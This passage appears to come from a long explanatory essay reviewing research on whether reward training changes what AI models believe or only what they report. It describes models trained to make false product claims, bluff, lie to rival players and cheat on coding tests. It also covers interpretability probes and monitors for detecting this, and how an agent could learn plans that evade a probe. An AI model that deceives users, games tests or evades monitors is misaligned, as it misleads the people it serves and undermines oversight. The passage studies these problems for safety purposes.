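In an experiment close to the phone example, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested language models as shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Each of 1,200 scenarios offered three products. The user could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of features. The researchers wrote three versions of every scenario, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user had asked about, showed that it did not, or left the entry blank. A second language model then classified what the assistant told the user.

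When the entry was blank, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, and correct negative answers fell from 61.9% to 25.8%. Users were happier with the trained model, and more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating.

To find out whether the model still believed the table, Liang and colleagues put the same question to it in multiple-choice form and took the probability of the first token of its answer as the strength of its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

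$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $p$ is the belief, $y$ is 1 if the assistant told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely (or reliably reverse them), and an index near 1 means that they are nearly unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model did not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

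The index is less specific evidence for that conclusion than its name suggests. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it claims a feature whenever its belief exceeds 0.5, the index is 0.13. If training lowers that threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although every claim still depends on the belief. A lower threshold would also fit another of the paper's results, that training increased positive claims most where belief was weak. On either interpretation, though, the change was in how the model goes from belief to claim.

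The rise to 84.5% is also weak evidence about beliefs, because the entry was blank and the model had no fact to lose. It shows that the model will make things up. The answer probabilities have a different limitation. They are another output of the weights that the reward changed, not a reading of activations, and they might have stayed accurate only because the training never touched the multiple-choice format. In the terms of the table above, they test whether the model can still use the fact in another task. The phone company could run the same kind of test by asking the technician's question.

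Reward training can also change a model's written reasoning in a similar direction. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with rewards for ten rounds in each of five settings and found that motivated reasoning rose steadily in all five.

#### A probe inside a bluffing model

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) read the activations directly, on a task where the model has to work out the truth. Each problem lists facts and rules for deriving new facts, and asks whether a certain goal follows. For example, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are facts, one rule derives $p_3$ from them, and another derives $p_4$ from $p_3$, then $p_4$ is derivable. Replacing a single condition in one rule can make $p_4$ underivable, so the researchers could produce pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers.

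The model earned a reward $b$ for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, even when that answer was false. This rule was designed to imitate code review in which no test can confirm the reviewer's verdict that a program is correct. On an underivable problem, the bluff always earned $b$, while the honest answer earned $r$ only if the model also listed every derivable fact, which it did with probability $p$. Bluffing therefore earns more on average when $b > pr$. The main model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B, started with $p = 0.77$, so $r$ had to be about 1.3 times $b$ for honesty to break even.

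Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The break-even point predicted the outcomes fairly well. None of the runs in which honesty initially earned more reward collapsed, which they define as giving honest answers on at most 20% of underivable problems. When $pr/b$ was 0.80, the honest answers nearly disappeared.

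Just below break-even, whether the model ended up honest depended on whether it could earn more reward by improving its honest answers. At $pr/b = 0.95$, four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model got better at its lists and $p$ rose to about 0.86. In matching control runs, honest answers earned $r$ at random, with the same initial probability but regardless of quality, and honesty collapsed in every run. So two rewards with the same initial average can produce an honest model or a bluffing one.

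Before any of this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to separate derivable from underivable problems, and they never refitted it. In ten collapsed models, which answered "derivable" almost every time, the old probe still ranked the problems with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models still represented the difference. This is the best direct evidence here that a model's belief can stay the same while its answers change.

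But anyone who used the probe with its original cutoff, as is normal, would have drawn the opposite conclusion. The scores of underivable problems had risen so far that the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, matching the bluff. In the runs that ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, the probe was still correct 91% to 99.6% of the time at the original cutoff.

A gradient measurement in the same paper suggests why the scores moved together. Before reward training, an update on one problem shifted the model's verdict on every other problem by almost the same amount, as though the model had a single adjustable bias towards "derivable". This kind of shift moves many scores past a cutoff without changing their order. The probe may also have tracked the model's upcoming answer as well as the truth, since the two nearly always agreed in the honest starting model.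 But that can't fully explain the AUROC that remained after reward training, because once the model gives nearly every problem the same answer, the answer can separate them only through small differences in how strongly the model leans towards it.

The reward may have helped preserve the distinction. A valid proof of a derivable goal still earned more than a bluff, and finding a proof takes much of the same work as discovering that none exists. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't change the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so their result shows that the collapsed model encodes the truth, but not that the model uses it.

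### Readings that imitate a lost belief

The ambiguity between truth and expected answer can cause larger errors than a misplaced cutoff. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The reward was 1 for telling an ally the truth, 1.5 for lying to a rival, and −2 for telling a rival the truth. Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to rivals on every test trial. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on the conversations with allies and applied it to the conversations with rivals, where its AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

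The information was unchanged. In the ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted there may track either. In the rival conversations they are opposites, so a probe whose AUROC for the truth is $a$ has an AUROC of $1 - a$ for the expected answer. Here that is 0.994, which means the supposed truth probe detected the expected answer almost perfectly.

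If a model had lost a belief, a probe would have no information left for ranking the trials and should score about 0.5. A score near zero therefore shows that something related to the truth is still present. Less extreme scores are harder to interpret. Jayabahu cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that the average AUROC of probes across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar subjects after reward training that never used the probes. That average could combine inverted probes with uninformative ones. Jayabahu did not reproduce the experiment, so the cause of the drop remains open.

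Refitting doesn't always solve the problem. In another test, Jayabahu gave an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) while keeping the weights the same. A single probe, fitted under one prompt and applied under 14 others, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000. For the prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the original probe scored 0.986, though both were perfect on the ally trials. A researcher who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that the model's representation of the truth had changed greatly. Refitted probes need training examples in which the truth and the expected answer differ, because without them refitting can itself produce the apparent change.

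The game is a weak test of belief because the prompt states the bit, so a successful probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit, but no model learned to deceive reliably in that version. The derivation problems are better in this respect because their prompts don't contain the answer. The perfect score of the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation shows that the truth was recoverable. But that probe also had about twice as many training examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

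### Whether the representation moves

So far, well-chosen probes have still been able to recover the old information. Other researchers have compared models before and after training that rewarded no false statements, to see how much of the models' internal structure survives.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with post-trained versions of each in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant. To find where a model stores a fact, they used pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true sentence and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the false one, replaced the activation at a single layer and token with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the model's output moved from "false" towards "true". They repeated this for each layer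 and token to map which activations affected the output.

For Llama, the maps before and after full post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. The match is a little weaker than it sounds, because Du, Li and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and individual places still differed by up to half of the scale. Activations saved from the raw model almost always worked when the researchers inserted them into the trained model, but activations from the trained model often failed in the raw one. Post-training apparently kept the old way of encoding facts and added new ones that a probe fitted on the raw model might not detect.

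The raw Llama's truth direction also worked in the trained models. A truth probe fitted on the raw model classified statements in the trained models with an accuracy within four percentage points, above or below, of a probe fitted on those models. When Du, Li and colleagues added the raw model's truth direction to the trained models' activations, it changed the models' verdicts about as effectively as their own directions did. So the representation passed a version of the use test, at least for direct questions about simple facts.

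By contrast, the direction that governs whether a model refuses a harmful request was very different before and after post-training. The fully trained Llama refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered that rate to 1%, but removing the raw model's direction lowered it only to 95%.

#### Tracking features through reward training

Those comparisons include stages that used no reward. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, isolated the reward stage by following Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of reward training on mathematics. They saved 13 copies of the model during training and trained one sparse autoencoder, their "Fixed-SAE Track", on activations pooled from all of them. A shared autoencoder gives each feature the same number and direction in every copy, whereas separately trained autoencoders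 number their features arbitrarily.

The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in the early layers and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The set of active features overlapped with the original set by 0.716, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share about 83% of their members. The features that grew stronger mostly fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around mathematical notation, while some of those that weakened related to the objects and units in a problem.

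Much of the model's apparent improvement came from formatting. The reward required the right number in a set answer format, and the untrained model often found the number but left out the format. Under this strict rule, training raised its accuracy from 5% to 17.5%. When Du, Tang and colleagues added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations, it reached 19.2% without any reward training. They also gave the untrained version of a related model 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that only the trained version had solved, and it solved them all. This suggests that short reward training mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, which resembles a change in reporting more than a change in belief.

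The method would miss some changes to beliefs, though. Du, Tang and colleagues didn't probe for truth, and their dictionary left just over half of the variation in the activations unexplained. A feature for "true" could also fire on one half of a set of statements before training and on the other half afterwards without any change in its average activation. It's also unclear how small the drift was in absolute terms, since a comparison of training runs elsewhere in the paper lists changes of up to 0.81 in single features. The finding that the drift was concentrated in late layers is more dependable.

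#### A direction that turned

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found much more movement in a smaller model. Nabi used 400 prompts, half mathematics problems and half factual recall questions, to compare Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics. Nabi defined the direction separating the two groups in each layer as the difference between their average activations. The cosine between the old and new directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) averaged 0.453 across the layers. In the last layer, activations for the same prompt before and after training had an average cosine of 0.489. A refitted probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00.

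This is the pattern a moved representation should produce, but Nabi never applied the old probe to the new model, so the table's other column is empty. A classifier that only counted words also reached an AUROC of 0.99 on these prompts. The refitted probe could therefore have succeeded by recognising mathematical vocabulary. Almost any working language model has to represent that vocabulary, so training probably could not have made the distinction unreadable.

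#### The largest model

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied a reader trained on the original GPT-OSS-20B to a later version of the model. GPT-OSS-20B is the largest model in any of these before-and-after comparisons. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted to detect reward hacking, here cheating on the tests that grade a program, before the model had learned to do it. A different language model wrote examples of cheating and of honest work, and they ran these through the original model to train the reader. The reader compresses the history of the model's activations into a short summary and scores each token for cheating.

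They then applied the unchanged reader to a version of the model that had gone through 360 steps of reward training and often cheated. The reader separated cheating tokens from the others with an AUROC of 0.995. Across 553 responses, it flagged every one labelled as cheating and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about exploits, which the labelling rules had missed because they examined only final answers. The reward in this test did not use the reader's scores, so evading the reader would not have earned the model more reward.

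Interpretability tools can detect cheating more easily than a belief the model doesn't report. When a model writes a program that forces its tests to pass, the exploit is in the program's text, and the model's activations have to represent the text it is writing. A belief that the model keeps out of its answer leaves no such trace.

### Why the results differ

Put together, the measurements range from a truth direction that hardly changed to a reasoning direction that turned by 63 degrees.

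| Study | Model | Training | What the researchers read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Post-training, with and without its later stages | Truth of simple statements | Old probe about as accurate as a new one |
| Du, Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 600 steps of reward on mathematics | Features in a shared dictionary | Overlap 0.716, most change near the output |
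| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B | Reward on mathematics, length unknown | Mathematics prompts against factual recall | Cosine 0.453, refitted AUROC 1.00 |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | GPT-OSS-20B | 360 steps of reward on coding | Cheating | Old reader's AUROC 0.995 |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Qwen2.5-3B | Typically 100 to 160 steps of reward that paid for bluffs | Whether a goal is derivable | Old probe's AUROC 0.92–0.99, cutoff wrong |

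Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because a probe can still work when the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.453. Suppose the two groups in the new model are six standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction. Along the old direction they would still be $6 \times 0.453 \approx 2.7$ standard deviations apart, enough for an AUROC of about 0.97. The probe would still rank the examples well, but its old cutoff could misclassify many of them if the average activation had shifted. Even without reward training, the direction depends on the method used to compute it. In the original Qwen3-0.6B, Nabi used two methods that both classified the prompts almost perfectly, but the resulting directions had an average cosine of only 0.85.

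The property that a direction represents matters at least as much. Developers use post-training to change how models handle harmful requests, and the refusal direction changed. The truth direction stayed stable, and developers have little reason to change whether a model takes Paris to be in France. Nabi's case fits this pattern, since the mathematics prompts came partly from GSM8K, the collection of school problems also used for the reward training. The model had learned a new way to begin its answers to those prompts, and Nabi read the activations at the last token before the answer. That could explain the drift near the output, which Du, Tang and colleagues also traced largely to formatting. It is a weaker explanation for the middle layers, where Nabi's direction turned the most. On this view, the stability of the truth direction offers limited reassurance about a belief that the reward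 works against.

The kind of training also differs. Du, Li and colleagues compared raw models with finished assistants and with versions trained only to imitate example answers, which involves no reward. The two Llama versions were each trained from the raw model, not one from the other, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reward either. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on of restricted form. This limits how the activations can change and probably helped the old reader. Nabi didn't know how long the public model was trained or with what settings, so 0.453 can't be attributed to any particular amount of reward.

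Model size is the hardest factor to assess because every comparison in the table also changes several other things. Du, Tang and colleagues found that training strengthened similar formatting features at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of what those features do were inconclusive in the two larger models. The small cosine at 0.6 billion parameters and the accurate reader at 20 billion are not enough to show that larger models are more stable.

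### What small models and mathematics tasks leave out

Training on mathematics rewards correct answers, so the model has no reason to misrepresent a sum. Such training can show ordinary drift, but not what happens when a true belief lowers the reward. The shopping, derivation and secret-bit experiments do contain that conflict, but the shopping experiment didn't read activations, and the secret-bit game put the truth in the prompt. Only the derivation experiment read activations for a conclusion the model had to work out for itself, and it used a 3-billion-parameter model on a single artificial task.

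Short runs may also show only the early effects of reward training. In the run that Du, Tang and colleagues followed, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, and most of it concerned format. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%, so the model was still acquiring some ability after it had learned the format. Slower changes, which would barely show in a run of a few hundred steps, could matter more when frontier developers train far larger models on many kinds of task. Those changes could also favour accurate beliefs, because such beliefs are useful in more ways to a model that has to succeed at many different tasks.

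The beliefs that safety researchers most need to read are also harder to study than beliefs about city names. The model judges during the conversation whether a user will check an answer or whether the conversation is a test, and researchers often have no settled answer they could use to fit a probe. Such a judgement can directly affect which answer earns the most reward. The facts that survived in these experiments had some protection from this, because they were in the prompt, no reward opposed them, or the model still needed the same reasoning to earn reward elsewhere.

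None of these experiments found a model losing a belief, but none of them made that an easy way to increase reward. In the earlier two-weight example, the policy gradient weakened the belief that the customer wouldn't check the manual, which had no other use. Reward training could similarly weaken a fact that a model learned in prediction training and now needs only for answers the reward penalises. None of these researchers trained a model against such a fact and then checked whether it was still there.

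## Agents with a separately trained world model

In a language model, prediction and reward train the same weights. In some other agents, one large network learns to predict what will happen, and smaller networks on top of it learn how good each situation is and what to do. The best-developed examples are the four generations of Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have built since 2019 to play video games and control simulated robots. They wanted agents that need less real experience, and an agent that can predict the results of its actions can practise on those predictions instead. The design also comes fairly close to Byrnes's two-store proposal, and an auditor can check where its gradients go.

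### How a Dreamer agent learns

The third generation, DreamerV3, was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. As Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe it, an encoder turns the current image $x_t$ into a compact code $z_t$. Another network keeps a running summary $h_t$ of what came before,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

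where $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's last action. Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the model state, which is all the information about the world that the agent uses to choose its actions. The model state can encode things that the current image doesn't show, such as lava behind a wall that the agent has just passed. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide for programmers, calls $h_t$ the "belief".

The agent also learns latent dynamics, so it predicts the next code instead of the next image. A dynamics predictor predicts the code $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before the image arrives.

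Several losses train these parts together. The prediction loss requires the model state to contain enough information to rebuild the image, predict the reward and predict whether the game continues. Two further losses compare the guessed code with the actual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max(1, \text{KL}[q\,\|\,\text{sg}(p)]).$$

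Here $q$ is the distribution over codes after seeing the image, $p$ is the distribution predicted before seeing it, KL measures how far apart they are, and sg is a stop-gradient. The first loss moves the prediction towards the code. The second has a tenth of the weight and moves the code towards the prediction, which makes codes easier to predict. The maximum switches off each loss when the two distributions are close enough. So even without any reward, the second loss pulls the encoding of an image slightly towards what the agent expected to see.

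The agent then practises in imagined rollouts, each starting from a model state that occurred in real play. At each step, the actor network chooses an action, the latent dynamics supply the next state, and the reward predictor estimates the reward. Each rollout lasts 16 steps and produces no images. A critic, the agent's value function, learns to predict the total reward that follows each state. The actor learns by policy gradient, with the critic's estimate subtracted from the reward.

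### Where the gradients stop

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) states that DreamerV2's world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts, so their gradients don't affect its representations. An update that teaches the agent to want diamonds therefore can't also make it believe that it has them.

In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the reward still reaches the model state through the reward-prediction loss. This loss is added to the image loss, and its gradient runs back through the model state into the encoder and the latent dynamics. DreamerV3's critic also trains on recorded real experience, with a loss weight of 0.3. According to PyTorch, this loss can also train the world model's representation in the version the Dreamer team maintains, because the gradient isn't stopped at the model state.

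| Training signal in DreamerV3 | Does it change the model state's encoding? |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the image | Yes |
| Matching guessed and actual codes | Yes |
| Predicting reward and whether the game continues | Yes |
| Critic, on recorded experience | Yes, in the Dreamer team's code |
| Critic, on imagined rollouts | No |
| Actor | No |

A test that checks only the first update could miss both paths that carry gradients back to the model state. DreamerV3 initializes the last layer of its reward predictor and critic to zero, so neither sends a gradient to the model state in that update. For the same reason, the missing gradient barrier in the earlier two-weight example could not be detected in the first step.

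The Dreamer versions also differ in how the actor learns. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first version, which trains the actor by passing the gradient of the predicted return back through the latent dynamics. This doesn't change the world model's weights, but it gives the actor information about how a small change in each action would change the return. If the reward included a probe's score on imagined states, the actor would also receive the gradient of that score, and could learn plans that evade the probe much faster than by trial and error. DreamerV2 kept this method for robot control and used the ordinary policy gradient for Atari games. DreamerV3 uses the policy gradient for all tasks, which is safer if an interpretability tool's output contributes to the reward.

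Reward training still selects among plans in every version of this design. DreamerV2 can simulate 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor. A rollout counts as a success in training if the world model wrongly predicts a reward or a probe misses something. When the agent tries the plan, it records what happens, and prediction training can then correct the world model's mistake. The probe's mistake goes uncorrected because the real reward contains it too.

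### Predicting a reward and being changed to obtain it

The reward-prediction loss is less dangerous than it sounds, because it trains the model state to predict the reward, not to raise it. Suppose the phone seller were a Dreamer agent. Let $b = 1$ encode that a phone leaks, and let the agent predict the reward for selling it as $\rho b$. Refunds make the true reward $-1$, and at first $\rho = -0.5$. As in the example of the friend in pain, which used the same numbers, the prediction error pushes $b$ up and exaggerates the leak. But the same error also moves $\rho$ towards $-1$, and once the prediction is correct, it stops pushing $b$. The image decoder's loss also counteracts the exaggeration, because a distorted state reconstructs the image less accurately.

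If training changed $b$ to increase the predicted reward, the gradient on $b$ would be $\rho$, which starts at $-0.5$ and moves to $-1$ as the agent learns how much a leak reduces its reward. This gradient would push $b$ towards "the phone doesn't leak", and it would not fade when the forecasts became accurate. Motivated belief requires such a gradient, and Dreamer's world model doesn't receive one.

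Reward prediction can still change which facts the model state contains. When the state has limited capacity, facts that help predict the reward take up more of it. If a probe's reading is part of the reward, the world model learns to predict when the probe will fire, and the actor can use these predictions to find plans that don't trigger it. An engineer could prevent reward prediction from changing the model state by training the reward predictor behind a stop-gradient, so that the predictor can use only the information that the other losses put there.

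### MuZero and models that only have to get values right

MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level, also plans with a learned model, but its model never has to predict an image. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it is trained. The program encodes a real situation, runs its model forward through the actions it took, and compares the results at each step with three targets: the reward it received, an estimate of the value, and the proportion of its search spent on each action. All the parts are trained jointly, so errors in predicting value also change the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition from one internal state to the next has no target of its own.

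Most of MuZero's training is still prediction. The reward target is the real reward, so overestimating it does not reduce the training loss. The third target, the policy, is different because it comes from a search for high reward. Training on it shapes the internal state to make the preferred action easy to read off.

The principle behind such models is value equivalence. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, the Bellman update gives the reward expected now plus the discounted value of the next situation:

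$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

A model is value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if it produces the same updates as the real environment for all of them, even if it is wrong about everything else. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses MuZero as its extended example. He et al. cite a proof that a simplified version of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on how far a model departs from a form of value equivalence.

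In the phone case, suppose that half of all sales pitches succeed, a sale pays 1 and nobody asks for a refund. Every phone is then worth 0.5 to the seller, and a model that doesn't distinguish leaky phones from sound ones gets every value right. A probe for leaks would find nothing in that model. The rewards didn't penalize a belief about leaks, but such a belief didn't help predict a phone's value. If the company later charges the seller 1 for each leaky phone sold, sound phones are worth 0.5 and leaky ones 0. If 30% of phones leak, the old model could at best give every phone the average value, 0.35.

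As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, only the true dynamics remain in the limit. So a model shaped by reward on a rich enough range of tasks would have to keep most facts. How close a practical agent gets to that limit is an empirical question.

#### How accurate the learned model is

Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, short forecasts were almost perfect, but errors grew steadily with the number of steps predicted, even within the length the model had trained on.

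The errors were largest for behaviour the agent was unlikely to choose. He and colleagues found this on all three tasks when they ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies the same agents later learned.

MuZero still plays well, because its search rarely visits those sequences. At each step it explores the action with the highest

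$$Q + c\,\pi\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1 + N},$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value, $\pi$ is the probability that the learned policy gives it, $N$ counts the visits to it so far, the sum is over all actions, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the search has spent 25 visits on an action with probability 0.9. The second term is then about 0.22 for that action and 0.06 for an untried action with probability 0.01. The search keeps ignoring the untried action unless its estimated value is higher by about 0.15.

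He et al. tested what happens without this guidance. They gave every action the same $\pi$ and replaced the learned value estimates at the end of each search with random play inside the model. Search with MuZero's model then failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. On Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far worse than the same search with a perfect model.

Good play is therefore weak evidence that an agent has accurate beliefs about actions it rarely takes. This matters because an auditor may want to know what the agent expects would happen if it took an action it never chooses, such as telling the customer about the leak. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the reward-based targets caused the errors, because every model gets worse where it has little data. He et al. leave a comparison with models that reconstruct their observations to future work. They expect such models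 might generalise better when data are scarce, because each observation carries more information than a reward.

Models trained on images have the same weakness. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on Dreamer 4's design, on 200 control tasks. Its mistakes were concentrated in situations that were rare in its training data. In one kind of failure, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. A probe for wall positions could read that state perfectly and still report the wrong layout. Hansen and Wang found three signals inside the model that detected such failures without labels, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.94, so an auditor could at least tell when the world model is probably wrong.

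### Dreamer 4 and a frozen world model

The fourth generation separates the stages more sharply. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train a two-billion-parameter agent on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without any interaction with the game. First, a tokenizer learns to compress video, and a transformer learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. Next, they add a policy head and a reward head, small networks that predict the human players' actions and the rewards in the recordings. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning to rollouts generated by the world model. This last stage updates only the policy head and a new value head, while the tokenizer, the transformer and the reward head stay fixed.

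During the reinforcement stage, this design fully achieves the separation described in the two-store proposal, because no value or policy update changes a weight that produces a belief. The agent still improved, making an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes and finding diamonds in 0.7%. Earlier agents limited to recorded data had found no diamonds. Hafner and colleagues also built a comparison agent on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and trained it only by imitation. It made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

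The middle stage keeps the world model less separate from reward. Its losses train the transformer as well as the heads, and the imitation loss uses only recordings in which the player completed one of the tasks. Reward therefore affects which actions shape the shared weights, although the transformer also keeps learning to predict video during this stage.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions there that bear on wishful belief. The policy and reward heads work from agent tokens, which hold the current task. These tokens can use information from the rest of the transformer, but the rest can't use information from them. Without this restriction, a model given the task of finding diamonds could learn to predict that diamonds will appear, because that instruction accompanies success in its recordings. The restriction applies only to the forward pass, so gradients from the two heads still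 flow back into the transformer.

The other precaution is to apply the video-prediction loss only to uniformly sampled sequences, "to avoid optimistic generations". These make up half of the training data in this stage, and the other half are successes that the team selected. Suppose that 1% of attempts at some task succeed. The success rate in the mixed data would be 50.5%, and a model trained on it to predict the next frames would predict success in about half of all attempts. The team blocked this data route in a real system by choosing which sequences each loss applies to.

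Like the earlier versions, Dreamer 4 selects among plans, but it limits this selection by penalising the policy for departing far from a frozen copy that imitates the human players. Hafner and colleagues report in a footnote that training the whole transformer during the reinforcement stage gives small benefits but takes more computation. A team that wanted those benefits would have to give up the barrier between reward learning and the world model.

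### LeCun's modular design

Yann LeCun proposed a more ambitious division, with separate modules for perception, a world model, cost, an actor and short-term memory, plus a configurator that prepares the others for each task (LeCun, 2022, slides). The cost module measures the agent's "discomfort". It consists of an immutable intrinsic cost (Rose-Hulman, 2024, lecture slides) and a critic that learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The actor searches for actions that the world model predicts will lead to low cost.

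Fixing an agent's basic drives and separating its modules doesn't by itself protect its beliefs from reward learning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes each module as differentiable, so that it can pass gradients to the modules before it. In planning, the actor uses the gradient of the cost to improve its actions. The same gradient would also reach the weights of perception and the world model unless the training program held them constant. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that all the modules except the actor and the intrinsic cost are deep networks trained by gradient descent. Whether the cost can change the agent's beliefs therefore depends on which losses update which networks, and the diagram of modules doesn't show this.

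The immutable cost also has the problem that Everitt and colleagues raised for fixed reward functions. Its input is the state that perception produces, and perception keeps learning, so drift in how perception represents states could make the cost penalise the wrong ones.

Later work has mostly developed the predictive part of the design. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of its pixels, so it doesn't have to forecast unpredictable detail. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, counts this approach as one of two research programmes central to the study of world models. For an auditor, it falls between Dreamer and MuZero, because reward doesn't determine what the model keeps and the model doesn't have to reconstruct the whole observation.

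### Insulated backbones in robot models

Robotics engineers have put a similar barrier into much larger networks, for a different reason. A vision-language-action model starts from a backbone already trained on images and text, and adds an action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal activity into continuous movements. The expert starts from random weights, so its early errors send large, uninformative gradients back into the backbone. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these gradients can damage the backbone's semantic knowledge and slow training.

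*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks those gradients. The two networks meet only in their attention layers, where the expert uses the backbone's keys $K_b$, which determine how much weight each token gets, and its values $V_b$, which carry the content. The method puts a stop-gradient on both, so that the expert computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_a\,[\text{sg}(K_b), K_a]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\,[\text{sg}(V_b); V_a],$$

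where $Q_a$, $K_a$ and $V_a$ are its own queries, keys and values and $d$ is their dimension. *FineART* (2026) derives what follows. The backbone never takes input from the expert, so its weights can affect the expert's loss only through $K_b$ and $V_b$. Since both count as constants, the gradient of that loss with respect to every backbone weight is exactly zero. The stop-gradient has to be present at every layer, because a single layer without it would reopen the path.

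*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* calls the barrier sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions itself, as tokens. Otherwise the backbone might not represent what the expert needs, such as the exact position of a handle. The expert can't make up for that because it gets visual information only through the backbone, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) observes of two current robot models. So the backbone still learns from actions, through a loss similar to the one used in its original training.

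*LabVLA* (2026), which describes a robot model for scientific laboratories, reports that training the backbone directly on the expert's loss made its representations less reliable for the expert to use. This is useful evidence that a barrier can protect a pretrained network of several billion parameters. But these robots learn by imitating recorded movements, without any reward, so nothing in their training favors a false belief about the handle. The derivation in *FineART* doesn't depend on what the loss measures, so the same stop-gradient would block a reward loss too. The robot results don't show how much distortion a reward would have caused without the stop-gradient.

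### What it costs to keep reward out

Several teams have measured what happens when reward does or doesn't shape a world model.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV2 | Reward gradients stopped, 55 Atari games | Better on 15, worse on 22, tied on 18 |
| Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV2 | Image gradients stopped, same games | Worse on 51 |
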